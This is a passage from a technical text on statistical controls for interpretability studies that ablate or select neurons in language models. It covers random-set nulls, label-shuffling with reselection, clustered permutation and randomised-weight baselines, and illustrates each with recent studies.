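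Their null hypothesis was that removing the candidate circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of draws. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the number of wins in 100 draws follows a binomial distribution, and 95 or more wins occur with probability 0.058. Rejecting the null at the 5% level therefore takes at least 96 wins. Rejection supports the claim that the candidate beats more than 90% of random circuits, which is more specific than the claim an ordinary p-value supports.

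The four circuits from trained transformers all passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from connections outside the candidate. When they drew from the whole model, the circuit for completing Python documentation failed. A random circuit drawn from the whole model can contain some of the candidate's own connections, which makes it harder for the candidate to outperform.

Whether random sets are drawn from all neurons or only from the unselected ones hardly matters when the selected set is small, but the difference grows with the share of the model's neurons that are selected. If 348 of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons are selected, a random set of the same size would contain on average 0.35 of them. Strictly, the Monte Carlo p-value requires drawing from all neurons, because the selected set is counted as one of the possible draws.

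In the opposite test, Shi and colleagues ablated everything except the candidate circuit. Two circuits in GPT-2 small reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is strong evidence that the two circuits are not arbitrary. However, one of them, which completes a range of years with a later year, worked just as well after about half its connections were removed, so a set can easily beat random sets even if it contains many members it does not need.

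### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used several matched controls to support the claim that language models stop working without a tiny group of "keystone" neurons. They count every row or column of a projection matrix as a neuron, so their sets include parts of attention blocks. They had each model answer four prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. For each prompt, they averaged every neuron's absolute activation over the generated tokens and kept the most active fraction within each matrix. Neurons kept for all four prompts became candidates. They then ablated increasing fractions of the ranked candidates and measured performance on benchmarks.

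In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this gave 90 keystone neurons out of about 1.25 million. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent after different ablations.

| Neurons ablated | MMLU (general knowledge) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | EvalPlus (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
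| 90 with high weight norm | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| 14,272 random | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| 43,136 random | 21.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the required form.

To test whether the type of matrix explained the collapse, Ji and colleagues drew all 90 random neurons from one type at a time. No accuracy fell by more than 4.6 points, so losing 90 neurons of one type does not always cause a collapse. However, the draws did not match the keystone set's mixture of types.

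The high-norm control gave a less clear result. In Llama, it did 5% to 41% as much damage as the keystone neurons, depending on the benchmark. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where the keystone set has 1,077 neurons, the range was 40% to 86%, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.8% to 10.8%. Choosing neurons only for their large weights reproduces much of the damage in that model, but not the complete collapse.

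Ji and colleagues also replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and matrix, and accuracy again fell to zero. So the collapse does not depend on setting the neurons to zero. But the result does not show that the choice of neurons matters, because the model loses the keystone neurons in both experiments. A null control for that question would replace 90 ordinary neurons in the same way.

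Ji and colleagues write that keystone neurons are "not an arbitrary high-activation subset", but their random neurons have ordinary activations, so the comparison does not control for activity. Equally active neurons may be scarce, because the ranking rule has already selected the most active ones. Neurons that appear on three of the four lists would be a reasonable substitute.

The last rows of the table come from a sweep to find how many random neurons must be ablated to cause the same collapse. All four accuracies reached zero at 144,064 neurons, about 1,600 times the size of the keystone set. That ratio depends on the test statistic. Ablating the keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text from 12 to 522, and random ablation reached that level between 72,000 and 101,000 neurons. Unless the draws excluded the keystone neurons, a random set of 144,064 would contain about ten of them,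 which may have contributed to the collapse.

### Weak opponents and rare disasters

A random set of 90 neurons contains a keystone neuron only about once in 150 draws. More generally, most neurons have little effect on any given output, so ablating a typical random set does almost no damage, which makes the control easy to pass. Ablating the high-norm neurons in Llama lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 20 points, compared with 1 point for random neurons. Nothing in the selection of these high-norm neurons involved mathematics, but a researcher could have called them "mathematics neurons" and reported that they passed a random control.

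Occasionally, though, a random set includes an essential neuron and does enormous damage, which gives the null distribution a long tail. Suppose 20 of Gemma 3 4B's neurons are essential. A random set of 348 then includes at least one of them about 2% of the time. With 20 random sets, there is a 67% chance that none includes an essential neuron, in which case the researcher will underestimate how much random sets vary. With 100 sets, that chance falls to 14%.

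A long tail makes means and standard deviations unreliable. In the layer-removal study, one draw with a perplexity of 204,370 and four at 350 would have a mean of about 41,000, which is far from all five values. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that the spread of its random sets kept growing with more draws, so it did not express effects in units of that spread. The Monte Carlo p-value is safer because it depends only on ranks.

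No method makes up for having very few draws. The p-value cannot fall below 1/2 with one random set, or below 1/4 with three. Ji and colleagues report their main random ablations without any measure of spread. In Qwen3 8B, ablating 126 random neurons lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.2% to 63.8% but moved the other three benchmarks by less than 2 points. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ablating the keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text from 69 to 521, and ablating the random ones raised it to 501. Readers cannot tell from a single figure whether these effects of random ablation are typical or come from unlucky draws. This uncertainty barely affects the main claim, because ablating the keystone neurons makes accuracy collapse completely, but it would matter greatly for a difference of a few points.

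### Neurons behind judgements of cognitive impairment

In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used more draws and stricter matching. They asked eight models that accept speech to judge whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. Five were reliable enough to study, in twelve combinations of model and input (speech, transcript or both).

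For each combination, Zhao and colleagues took 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly and confidently. They measured how often each MLP neuron was active for the two groups and ranked the neurons by the difference. They then selected two sets, each containing 0.5% of the model's MLP neurons. One set held the neurons that were more active for healthy speakers by the widest margin, and the other held those that were more active for impaired speakers by the widest margin. This gave 24 sets across all combinations, with thousands of neurons in each. If a set of "healthy" neurons supports the answer "healthy", ablating it should push the model towards "impaired". They tested this on recordings of other speakers.

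For every selected set they drew 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. They compared the selected set's effect $x$ with the mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s_y$ of the $K = 20$ random effects:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar y}{s_y\sqrt{1 + 1/K}}$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the variation of a single random set around the mean, and the $1/K$ accounts for uncertainty about the mean itself. Without the 1, the test would only check whether the selected set differs from the average random set. Zhao and colleagues found such a difference for 21 of the 24 selected sets, including some that several of their own random sets had beaten. Treating the recordings as the sample was even worse, because 75% to 95% of their tests between random sets then came out significant. The models are deterministic, so any two sets of neurons produce somewhat different answers, and a test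 over recordings easily detects the difference.

Seven of the 24 sets passed on both test statistics, the changes in the probability and log-odds of "impaired". The four strongest sets shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, while the average shift from their random sets was at most 0.17. In the model Kimi-Audio, ablating one set of "healthy" neurons reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random sets.

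The $t$-test assumes that the random effects follow a normal distribution, so a long tail would violate it. Zhao and colleagues found few signs of a long tail, but they acknowledge that 20 values are a weak check. They could not rely on ranks alone because of the correction for multiple tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, requires the $k$-th smallest of 24 p-values to be at most $0.05 \times k/24$. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible rank-based p-value is 1/21, so at least 23 of the 24 selected sets would have had to beat all their random sets. Nine did, compared with about one expected by chance. With 53 random sets for each selected set, nine such results would have been enough, since 1/54 is just below $0.05 \times 9/24$.

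### When matching removes the effect

Zhao and colleagues then compared the eight strongest selected sets with 20 sets matched on layer, activation frequency and mean activation. Six passed, including the four with the largest effects, but the evidence was weaker. The corrected p-values for those four rose from at most 0.002 against layer-matched sets to 0.040. The comparison also favored these eight sets, because Zhao and colleagues had picked them for their large effects on the same recordings.

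The result was weaker mainly because the activity-matched sets had much more varied effects. In one case, ablating the selected set shifted the log-odds by −2.63, while ablating the matched sets shifted them by an average of −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.86. In another, the selected set shifted the log-odds by −0.83, in the expected direction, while the matched sets averaged +1.60, about twice the effect in the opposite direction.

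This doesn't make activity-matched sets a better null for every claim. The ranking rule selects neurons by differences in activation frequency, and neurons with similar activation statistics often share part of the same difference between healthy and impaired speakers. Zhao and colleagues found that in several cases the difference in the activity-matched sets was close to or larger than that in the selected set. If the matched neurons also influence the decision, the null distribution includes some of the real effect. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the layer-matched sets as their main null and limited their claim to a comparison with the same number of neurons at the same depth.

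Matching controls on a property is appropriate when that property could be a rival explanation for the result, but not when it is part of the claim. If a researcher claims that arithmetic depends on neurons in late layers, matching by layer removes the difference being tested. If some neurons matter for arithmetic because they fire on nearly every sum, matching on how often neurons fire on sums will mostly select other arithmetic neurons. Matching on activity in unrelated text instead would avoid some of this problem. Strict matching doesn't always remove the effect. Cho and colleagues chose features for how closely they aligned with a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. They then drew controls with similar alignment, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

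The result can also depend on the intervention. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues shifted the selected neurons' activations along the average difference between the groups instead of setting them to zero. Random neurons have smaller differences, so the team enlarged their shifts to match the selected neurons' total in each layer. None of the 21 comparisons remained significant after correction, so the evidence for these neurons comes only from ablation.

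Random sets also showed that diagnostic information is spread widely through the network, even where a small set of neurons has an unusually large influence on the answer. A classifier trained on the selected neurons' activations separated impaired from healthy speakers with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired speaker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.) Classifiers trained on layer-matched random neurons did almost as well, so the high AUC is not evidence that the information is concentrated in the selected neurons.

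### Neurons selected for other tasks

A set of neurons whose ablation lowers accuracy on a task more than ablating random neurons may be important for everything the model does. Li and Subramani tested for this by ablating one task's set and measuring accuracy on another. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores, and they kept the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts.

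On most tasks, ablating sets of attention heads and MLP blocks chosen by attribution hurt performance more than ablating random sets of the same size and composition. But when the components were ranked by integrated gradients, ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's set. The gap was 5.4 points with a second attribution method. The random control correctly showed that these components matter, but not that they matter for one task in particular.

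For individual neurons, by contrast, ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's when integrated gradients selected them, and 26.8 points more with the second method. One exception was the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence, where ablating the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. The selected neurons also included only about 4% of the high-scoring neurons on a typical prompt, so even a task-specific set may explain little of how the model does the task.

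Neuron sets selected for other tasks make good controls because they come from the same ranking rule. If the rule favours active neurons or influential layers, it does so for every task, so the researcher doesn't have to identify and match each property. The sets can still differ in size, since the number of neurons that recur across prompts varies between tasks. Closely related tasks may also legitimately share neurons, which makes a set look less specific than it is.

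In the study of cognitive impairment, Zhao and colleagues used judgements of the speaker's gender as the other task. Six of the seven sets of neurons they tested left every gender decision unchanged, but the models were nearly certain about gender, so those decisions were harder to change. On log-odds, a more sensitive measure, five of the sets stayed within the range of their random sets.

### Damage from the size of the change

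Ablation can also do harm by pushing activations out of their normal range, and the amount of harm depends on the replacement value. When Shi and colleagues used values from altered prompts, they found two tasks where removing a candidate circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they used zeros. Random neurons are a poor control for such effects if ablating them changes the residual stream less than ablating the selected ones does.

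Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a null for block ablation in image-recognition networks. They replaced a block's output with its average, which adds a vector $\Delta$ to the residual stream. For the null, they shuffled the entries of $\Delta$ and added the result at the same place. The shuffled vector has the same norm as $\Delta$ but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

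In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled vectors lowered it by almost the same amount (average difference −0.016 points, 90% interval −0.044 to +0.016). In DeiT-Small, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the null did, so the method can detect a difference. Removing all the attention blocks of the MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for the strictest shuffled version, which suggests that the blocks partly compensate for one another when only one is missing.

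The number of shuffles mattered here as well. In the largest MambaVision model, three block ablations appeared to do more damage than their nulls with one shuffle, but not with ten. Shuffling can also do too much damage, because it may move large values into entries that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled vectors caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. A neuron study could shuffle the $\Delta$ of its selected set in the same way, and ideally also run a version that randomly flips the signs of the entries, which preserves their magnitudes.

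*Prune to Probe* (2026) temporarily switches off neurons to test whether a model has settled on an answer. It excludes fragile cases, in which random interventions alone change the outcome substantially, even when the targeted intervention changes it much more.

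## Controls that shuffle the labels and repeat the selection

Random neurons are a weak control for a selected set, because they were not picked for their scores. In a selection-matched null, the researcher shuffles the labels of the prompts, scores every neuron again, selects neurons with the same ranking rule and measures their effect. The result shows how large an effect the whole procedure finds when the labels mean nothing.

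### Control tasks

A well-known early use of random labels in language-model research was to test probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe can do well because the activations encode parts of speech, or because it has memorised which words are nouns. To distinguish these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The language model cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

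A control task differs from a permutation test because it gives every occurrence of a word, such as "dog", the same random tag. A probe with enough capacity can therefore do well even on new sentences. If each occurrence had its own random tag, accuracy on new sentences would fall to chance, however much the probe could memorise. Control tasks also have no selection step, because the probe reads all the activations it receives rather than a top-ranked subset of neurons.

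### The procedure

A selection-matched null has six steps.

1. Run the complete analysis with the real labels and store the test statistic, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels among units that are exchangeable, such as prompts, pairs of prompts or whole topics.
3. Recompute the attribution score of every neuron with the shuffled labels.
4. Apply the ranking rule again, including any choice of layer, cut-off or penalty that depended on the labels.
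5. Measure the newly selected set in the same way as the real one, and store the result, $T_b$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 $B$ times and compute the Monte Carlo p-value.

The compute needed depends on the score and the test statistic. Shuffling labels does not change any activations, so for a difference in means the researcher runs the model once on each prompt and reuses the stored values. For 100 prompts and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, this means storing about 35 million values, and thousands of shuffles take little compute. Attribution patching needs the gradient from both prompts of a pair, since a shuffle may exchange their roles, but the researcher can store both gradients. Ablation takes the most compute because every shuffle selects different neurons. Ablating 999 selected sets on 100 prompts takes 99,900 runs of the model.

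If researchers select neurons on one half of the prompts and measure them on the other, they can shuffle the labels in the selection half only. The ranking rule then picks null sets using meaningless labels, and the researchers test these sets on the real behaviour. Any bias in the ranking rule toward active neurons or influential layers also affects these null sets, as it does neurons selected for another task.

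### Shuffling too late

A common error is to select the neurons with the real labels and shuffle only afterwards. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with meaningless labels, the top 348 neurons had a mean absolute gap of 0.71. If the researcher keeps these neurons and shuffles the labels, the gap falls to about 0.16. None of 999 shuffles would come near 0.71, so the test would give p = 0.001 for meaningless labels. If the researcher selects again after every shuffle, each null set also has a gap of about 0.71, and the p-value is equally likely to be large or small.

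Partial versions of this error are harder to spot. A researcher may keep the 1,000 neurons that best separate the real labels, then shuffle the labels and refit only a classifier on those neurons. The classifier's null results look properly randomised, but the neurons were selected using the real labels. The same problem occurs if the researcher chooses the best layer once, using the real labels, and shuffles only within it.

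Keeping the neurons fixed is correct when the researcher chose them on other prompts. Shuffling the labels of held-out prompts then validly tests whether these neurons are related to the labels, because the researcher did not use the held-out labels to choose the neurons.

### Pairs and clusters

Many neuron studies use pairs of prompts that differ in one word, with one labelled A and the other B. Activations within a pair are therefore similar, so the researcher should swap labels within pairs. A free shuffle can give both prompts of a pair the same label, which brings the large differences between pairs into the null distribution. If a neuron's activations on paired prompts have a correlation of 0.8, a free shuffle makes the null distribution about 2.2 times too wide, and a real effect would have to be about 2.2 times as large to pass.

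Shuffling labels freely across prompts produces too many false positives when prompts with correlated activations share a label. Suppose the 100 prompts are 20 questions, each in five wordings that carry the same label. If activations within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference in mean activation between labels is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ times what a free shuffle implies. A test at the 5% level would then reject a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time. Shuffling labels among the 20 questions, with each question's wordings kept together, avoids this.

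Robbani's study of demographic groups in Mistral-7B shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Robbani treated all 32 attention heads of a layer as one unit, replaced their outputs with values from a prompt about another group, and measured whether the model's predicted survey answers moved towards that group's real answers. The study covered six types of group, such as race combined with political ideology, with 12 pairs of groups per type and 20 questions per pair. To test the results, Robbani compared each layer's effect with that of a random layer, then repeatedly flipped the signs of these differences at random and recorded the best of the 32 layers each time.

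When Robbani flipped the 240 items separately, the best layer was significant for four of the six types, with p-values from 0.0005 to 0.036. But the 20 questions in a pair use the same two group descriptions. When Robbani flipped whole pairs, using all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations, no type was significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.066. The effect for race and ideology did hold up at layer 11, which earlier evidence had singled out before the sweep. Its p-value there was 0.002, and it survived correction for twelve tests.

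The same study also searched for heads whose distances between groups match those in the survey. Thirty groups give 435 distances, but each group contributes to 29 of them, so the distances are not exchangeable. Robbani therefore shuffled the group names in the survey data, rather than the distances, and recalculated the distances from the shuffled data.

Robbani shuffled the labels 2,000 times, each time rescoring all 1,024 attention heads and keeping the highest correlation. That correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type of group, and the 5% threshold was 0.34 to 0.46. With the real labels, the best head exceeded the threshold for all six types. The full study scored 1,089 locations, including the residual stream and the MLP outputs. This null repeats only the search over heads, so it supports claims about the best head but not about the best of all 1,089 locations.

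### Repeating an adaptive search

Reselection matters even more when the analysis searches in several stages. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for attention heads that make a model's answer depend on how often a symbol appears. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As. They compared prompts containing 50 Bs with prompts containing 150 and measured the change in the logit difference between two answer words.

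The search ranked all 384 heads of Pythia-410M by an attribution score and tested a shortlist one head at a time. It then built a set of at most 12 heads by repeatedly adding the head that most helped the set remove the effect of the count when ablated and reproduce it when patched. The selected sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, whereas random heads from the same layers removed 2% to 7%. This gap is hard to interpret alone because the random heads were not chosen by a search.

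Li and colleagues ran 99 trials in which they randomised the labels of prompt pairs and repeated the adaptive search for heads. The search with the real labels outperformed all 99, which gives p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with that many trials. This is good evidence that the search finds more than it would with arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show that the selected heads are the only ones that could produce the effect.

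This test is possible for only one of the paper's four ways of ordering the symbols. In the other three, a fixed rule determines the order, so there is exactly one prompt for each count, and running it repeatedly adds no information. Swapping the labels of a single pair only reverses the sign of the effect. More generally, if the test statistic ignores the sign, $n$ distinct pairs give at most $2^{n-1}$ different results, so five pairs cannot reach p = 0.05, and reaching p = 0.01 takes at least eight.

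### Choosing a statistic that survives shuffling

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied label shuffling to features from a sparse autoencoder, not to neurons. They collected 4,000 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, half to introspective questions such as "What fascinates you?" and half to practical questions on topics like recipes and car repair. They looked for features that were more active in introspective answers containing philosophical words than in practical answers. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 3.34, and never reached 31.55.

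They ranked the features by a different score, a z-score that takes each feature's difference, subtracts the mean difference across all features and divides by the standard deviation of those differences. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that such a z-score can be larger with random labels than with real ones. Shuffling makes nearly all the differences smaller, so their standard deviation shrinks too. If the largest difference falls from 30 to 1.5 while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.04, the z-score rises from about 30 to 37.5, although the signal is gone. The standardised gap $d_i$ largely avoids this problem because it divides by a neuron's own variation across prompts, which shuffling usually changes little.

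The null was computed from raw differences, so the test does not repeat the ranking that selected the features. The feature with a difference of 31.55 ranked only 15th. The top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87, still far above the null interval.

More seriously, they shuffled individual answers, although up to 100 answers came from the same prompt. If a feature has an activation of 60 in every answer about changing a tyre and zero elsewhere, shuffling labels among the 40 prompts always produces a gap of 3 between two groups of 20 prompts. Shuffling single answers spreads the tyre answers across both groups, so the typical gap is only about 0.3. The null mean of 1.43 is therefore probably too low. The rejected hypothesis was also weak, since answers about consciousness and answers about tyres differ in many obvious ways.

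### Shuffling one part of a system

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, studied MLP neurons to detect when a model is about to call an external tool, such as a search engine, that it doesn't need, or fail to call one that it does. Their system uses a detector to predict these mistakes from selected neurons, and a gate that adds a steering direction to the MLP outputs only when the detector fires.

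Either the direction or the gate could cause an improvement, so Ke and colleagues randomised them separately. The controls for the direction included directions built from shuffled labels and from random neurons. The control for the gate shuffled which prompts received the intervention. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Unneeded calls | Correct calls when a tool was needed |
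|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.1 | 75.6 |
| Full system | 3.4 | 91.1 |
| Shuffled gate | 24.3 | 71.1 |
| Random direction, real gate | 5.6 | 80.0 |

Shuffling the gate removed almost all the benefit, so the system depends on intervening on the right prompts. Ke and colleagues conclude that the direction also matters, but the results support this mainly for correct calls. A random direction with the real gate achieved about 91% of the reduction in unneeded calls, which suggests that disturbing the model at the right moment is often enough to prevent an unneeded call.

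Neither control repeats the selection of neurons. The ranking rule combines the 3% of neurons that contribute most in failed attempts with the 3% that contribute most in correct ones. The combined sets contain 3.1% to 4.6% of all neurons, so the two lists share between about half and nearly all of their members. Shuffling the labels and repeating the selection would show whether the labels have much influence on which neurons are chosen. Other results give reason to doubt that they do. Random sets of the same size detected mistakes almost as well, with an AUC at most 0.011 lower, and steering the neurons with the largest weights in the detector had no more effect than control interventions (p = 0.238).

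### Nulls as an entry requirement

*Calibrated concept profiles* makes the most extensive use of these controls on individual neurons. In this paper, Piotr Wilam measured how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B respond to Python elements such as the `for` loop. The model has 147,456 MLP neurons. For each element, Wilam generated 720 prompts that use it (set A) and 720 that contain the same word in another role, for example `for` inside a comment (set B). Wilam used a third set, made up of ordinary code, to measure each neuron's normal variation at similar positions.

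A neuron's entry in the profile is its mean activation on set A minus its mean on set B, divided by that normal variation. Subtracting the set B mean removes the response to the word itself, and Wilam compares this subtraction to a control task. The selected set is the 5% of neurons with the largest entries, 7,373 in all.

Wilam required each profile to pass two null tests before interpreting it. The scrambled null shuffles the labels A and B among the prompts and recomputes the profile. The split-half null divides one set of prompts in half and subtracts one half from the other, so any difference comes from the sampling of prompts. Both tests measured the length of the profile vector in layer 12. To pass, the real profile had to be longer than 95% of the null profiles.

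Wilam ran both tests on the 31 elements that had activations for single prompts, with 20 null profiles each. All 31 passed. The typical real profile was 10.7 times as long as the 95th percentile of the scrambled null and 12.8 times as long as that of the split-half null. The smallest ratios were 7.2 and 6.0, respectively.

These margins are probably too large, because the scramble relabels prompts one at a time. The prompts in each set come from only eight code shapes, with 90 prompts per shape. If activations within a shape were correlated at 0.2, shuffling whole shapes would make the null profiles about 4.3 times as long. All 31 elements would still pass, but at a correlation of 0.6 the weakest would fail. Similarly, in another part of the study, Wilam noticed that drawing new prompts from the same shapes made the results look too precise, and began resampling whole shapes to calculate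 intervals.

The two tests also assess the profile as a whole. A long profile shows that some neurons respond differently to A and B, but not that any particular neuron belongs among the 7,373. To confirm that a neuron belongs there, the researcher would have to select the top 5% again after each scramble or use a max-statistic test.

#### The untrained network

Wilam also ran the same prompts through a network with the same architecture but random weights. Two independently generated batches of prompts produced profiles with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with trained weights and about 0.71 with random weights. In the untrained network, the sets selected from the two batches had an overlap of 0.28, compared with an expected 0.05 for two random 5% sets. The prompts and architecture alone therefore make a selection moderately repeatable. In the earliest trained version, the overlap was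 0.84.

Shuffled labels and random weights gave different baselines for linear probes trained to distinguish A from B. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50%. With real labels and random weights, probes on the MLP neurons reached a median accuracy of 80%, because even a random network passes on information about its input. A researcher who compared a trained model only with shuffled labels could wrongly attribute much of the probes' accuracy to what the model had learned.

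#### Ablation against 320 random sets

Wilam then ablated the selected neurons for 16 elements whose grammar fixes the next token at certain positions. The effect on the model's prediction error at those positions grew during training. After 4 billion training tokens, ablating the selected set raised the error by a median of 0.06 nats more than ablating an average random set of the same size. After 84 billion it was 0.25 nats, and after 2,034 billion it was 0.40. (A nat is a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms.)

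A stricter test compared the selected set with 320 random sets, separately for each of the 16 elements. The selected set did more damage than every random set for 2 elements at the first checkpoint, 8 at the second and 8 at the last. All of these results remained significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests. With 16 tests, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. The lowest p-value possible with 320 random sets is 1/321, or 0.003115, so 320 sets were just enough, and with 200 no element could have passed.

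Beating all 320 random sets is hard when each contains 5% of the network, because a neuron essential to the whole model would appear in about 16 of them. The eight elements that failed this test at the last checkpoint may therefore still have relevant neurons. The neurons selected for the eight elements that passed are not necessarily specific to those elements. Wilam found that the neurons selected for `for` were concentrated among those also selected for many other elements.

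### Shuffled labels against random directions

One way to make a control stronger is to build it from shuffled labels and then test it on the real behaviour. *What Would Falsify It?* shows how much this can change a conclusion, although it studies directions in the residual stream rather than neurons. The model answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue strongly affected the model's answers, but its explanations rarely mentioned it. The experiments tested whether the cue still influenced the computation behind the explanation.

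The study fitted directions that predict which option the cue named, erased them from the residual stream and measured how the start of the explanation changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the fitted direction had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. This effect was small but clearly different from zero, and in all three repetitions it exceeded the effect of a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations.

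However, a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, above the limit of less than half set in advance for the null. The size of the intervention does not explain this failure, because erasing the shuffled direction changed the activations by 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as erasing the real one. Erasing the random direction changed them by about 1.9 times as much but had less effect.

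The shuffled direction is the stricter control because it is fitted to the same differences between prompts with different cues, so it can still capture general ways in which activations change with the cue. For the same reason, a result that fails this control may still reflect some general influence of the cue. The study therefore concludes only that it has not established a causal role.

For Wilam's neurons, the equivalent control would scramble the labels, select 7,373 neurons with the same ranking rule, and ablate them at the same positions. It would show whether ablating neurons selected with the real labels does more damage than ablating those selected with scrambled labels.

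Passing the shuffled-label null is not enough if the real and shuffled interventions differ in size. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component along the real direction with its value under the other cue met every preset criterion. But this replacement changed the activations almost three times as much as the shuffled control did, which could explain its larger effect.

### Meaning and its correlates

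Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else about a prompt, including its wording, length and format. A significant result therefore shows that the neurons respond to something correlated with the label, which may not be what the label means.

Robbani tested whether similar group names could explain the correlation with the survey. The prompts about different groups differed only in words such as "Democrat" or "Hindu", and groups with similar names might also have similar opinions. A small language encoder given only these words produced distances that correlated with the survey at 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani statistically controlled for this word similarity, the correlation for one attention head fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for groups defined by education and income. It remained significant for five of the six types of group, but not for race and religion (p = 0.056), which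 had passed the max-statistic test.

Wilam's profile for the Python statement `with` exceeded the scrambled null by a factor of 7.2, but part of it reflected other code. The A and B prompts differed in their accompanying statements, despite an attempt to match them. After Wilam reweighted the B prompts to correct this, the new set of selected neurons overlapped the original by 0.77, well below the 0.92 to 0.94 expected from redrawing the prompts. The same correction hardly changed the neuron selection for the `for` statement.

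When a researcher has measured a property that correlates with the label, shuffling labels only among prompts that share the same value of that property can help control for it. To test for French neurons independently of prompt length, for example, the researcher can group prompts by length and shuffle the language labels within each group. Each group must contain prompts in both languages. Shuffling cannot separate two properties that always occur together. In *What Would Falsify It?*, the answer under discussion stayed fixed while the cue changed, so changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. Separating the cue's identity from its agreement with the answer would require new prompts in which the two vary independently.

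## Controls that randomise the network

Controls that use random neurons or shuffled labels leave the trained network unchanged, so they cannot show how much of a result comes from the architecture and the prompts alone, as Wilam's untrained network illustrated. To measure this, researchers repeat the whole analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism, usually the same architecture with random weights, and compare the two results.

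### The dead salmon and the saliency maps

The best-known analysis of a system without the relevant mechanism comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, and without correcting for multiple tests, some seemed to respond. After correction, no clusters of such voxels remained. *Go Figure* points out that people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its only message was that researchers should correct for multiple tests.

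*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT. When a BERT model with entirely random weights was run on 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations too. Correction does not rule out results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a random network.

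In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues made random networks a standard check for methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes their two tests. In the first, the researcher replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and the highlighted regions should change substantially. In the second, the researcher trains a new network on shuffled labels, and the regions should again change. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first test. A method that fails cannot be explaining what the network learned, though it may still be uninformative even if it passes.

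What counts as a substantial change depends on the measure, so *Playing the network backward* (2026) also compares two independently randomised copies of each image network. Suppose attributions from the trained and randomised networks differ by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If attributions from two unrelated random networks also differ by 0.6, then nothing of the trained network's attribution is left, even though a difference below 1 may suggest some similarity.

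### What each kind of randomisation keeps

A researcher can randomise a network completely or only in part.

| Variant | What stays the same | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
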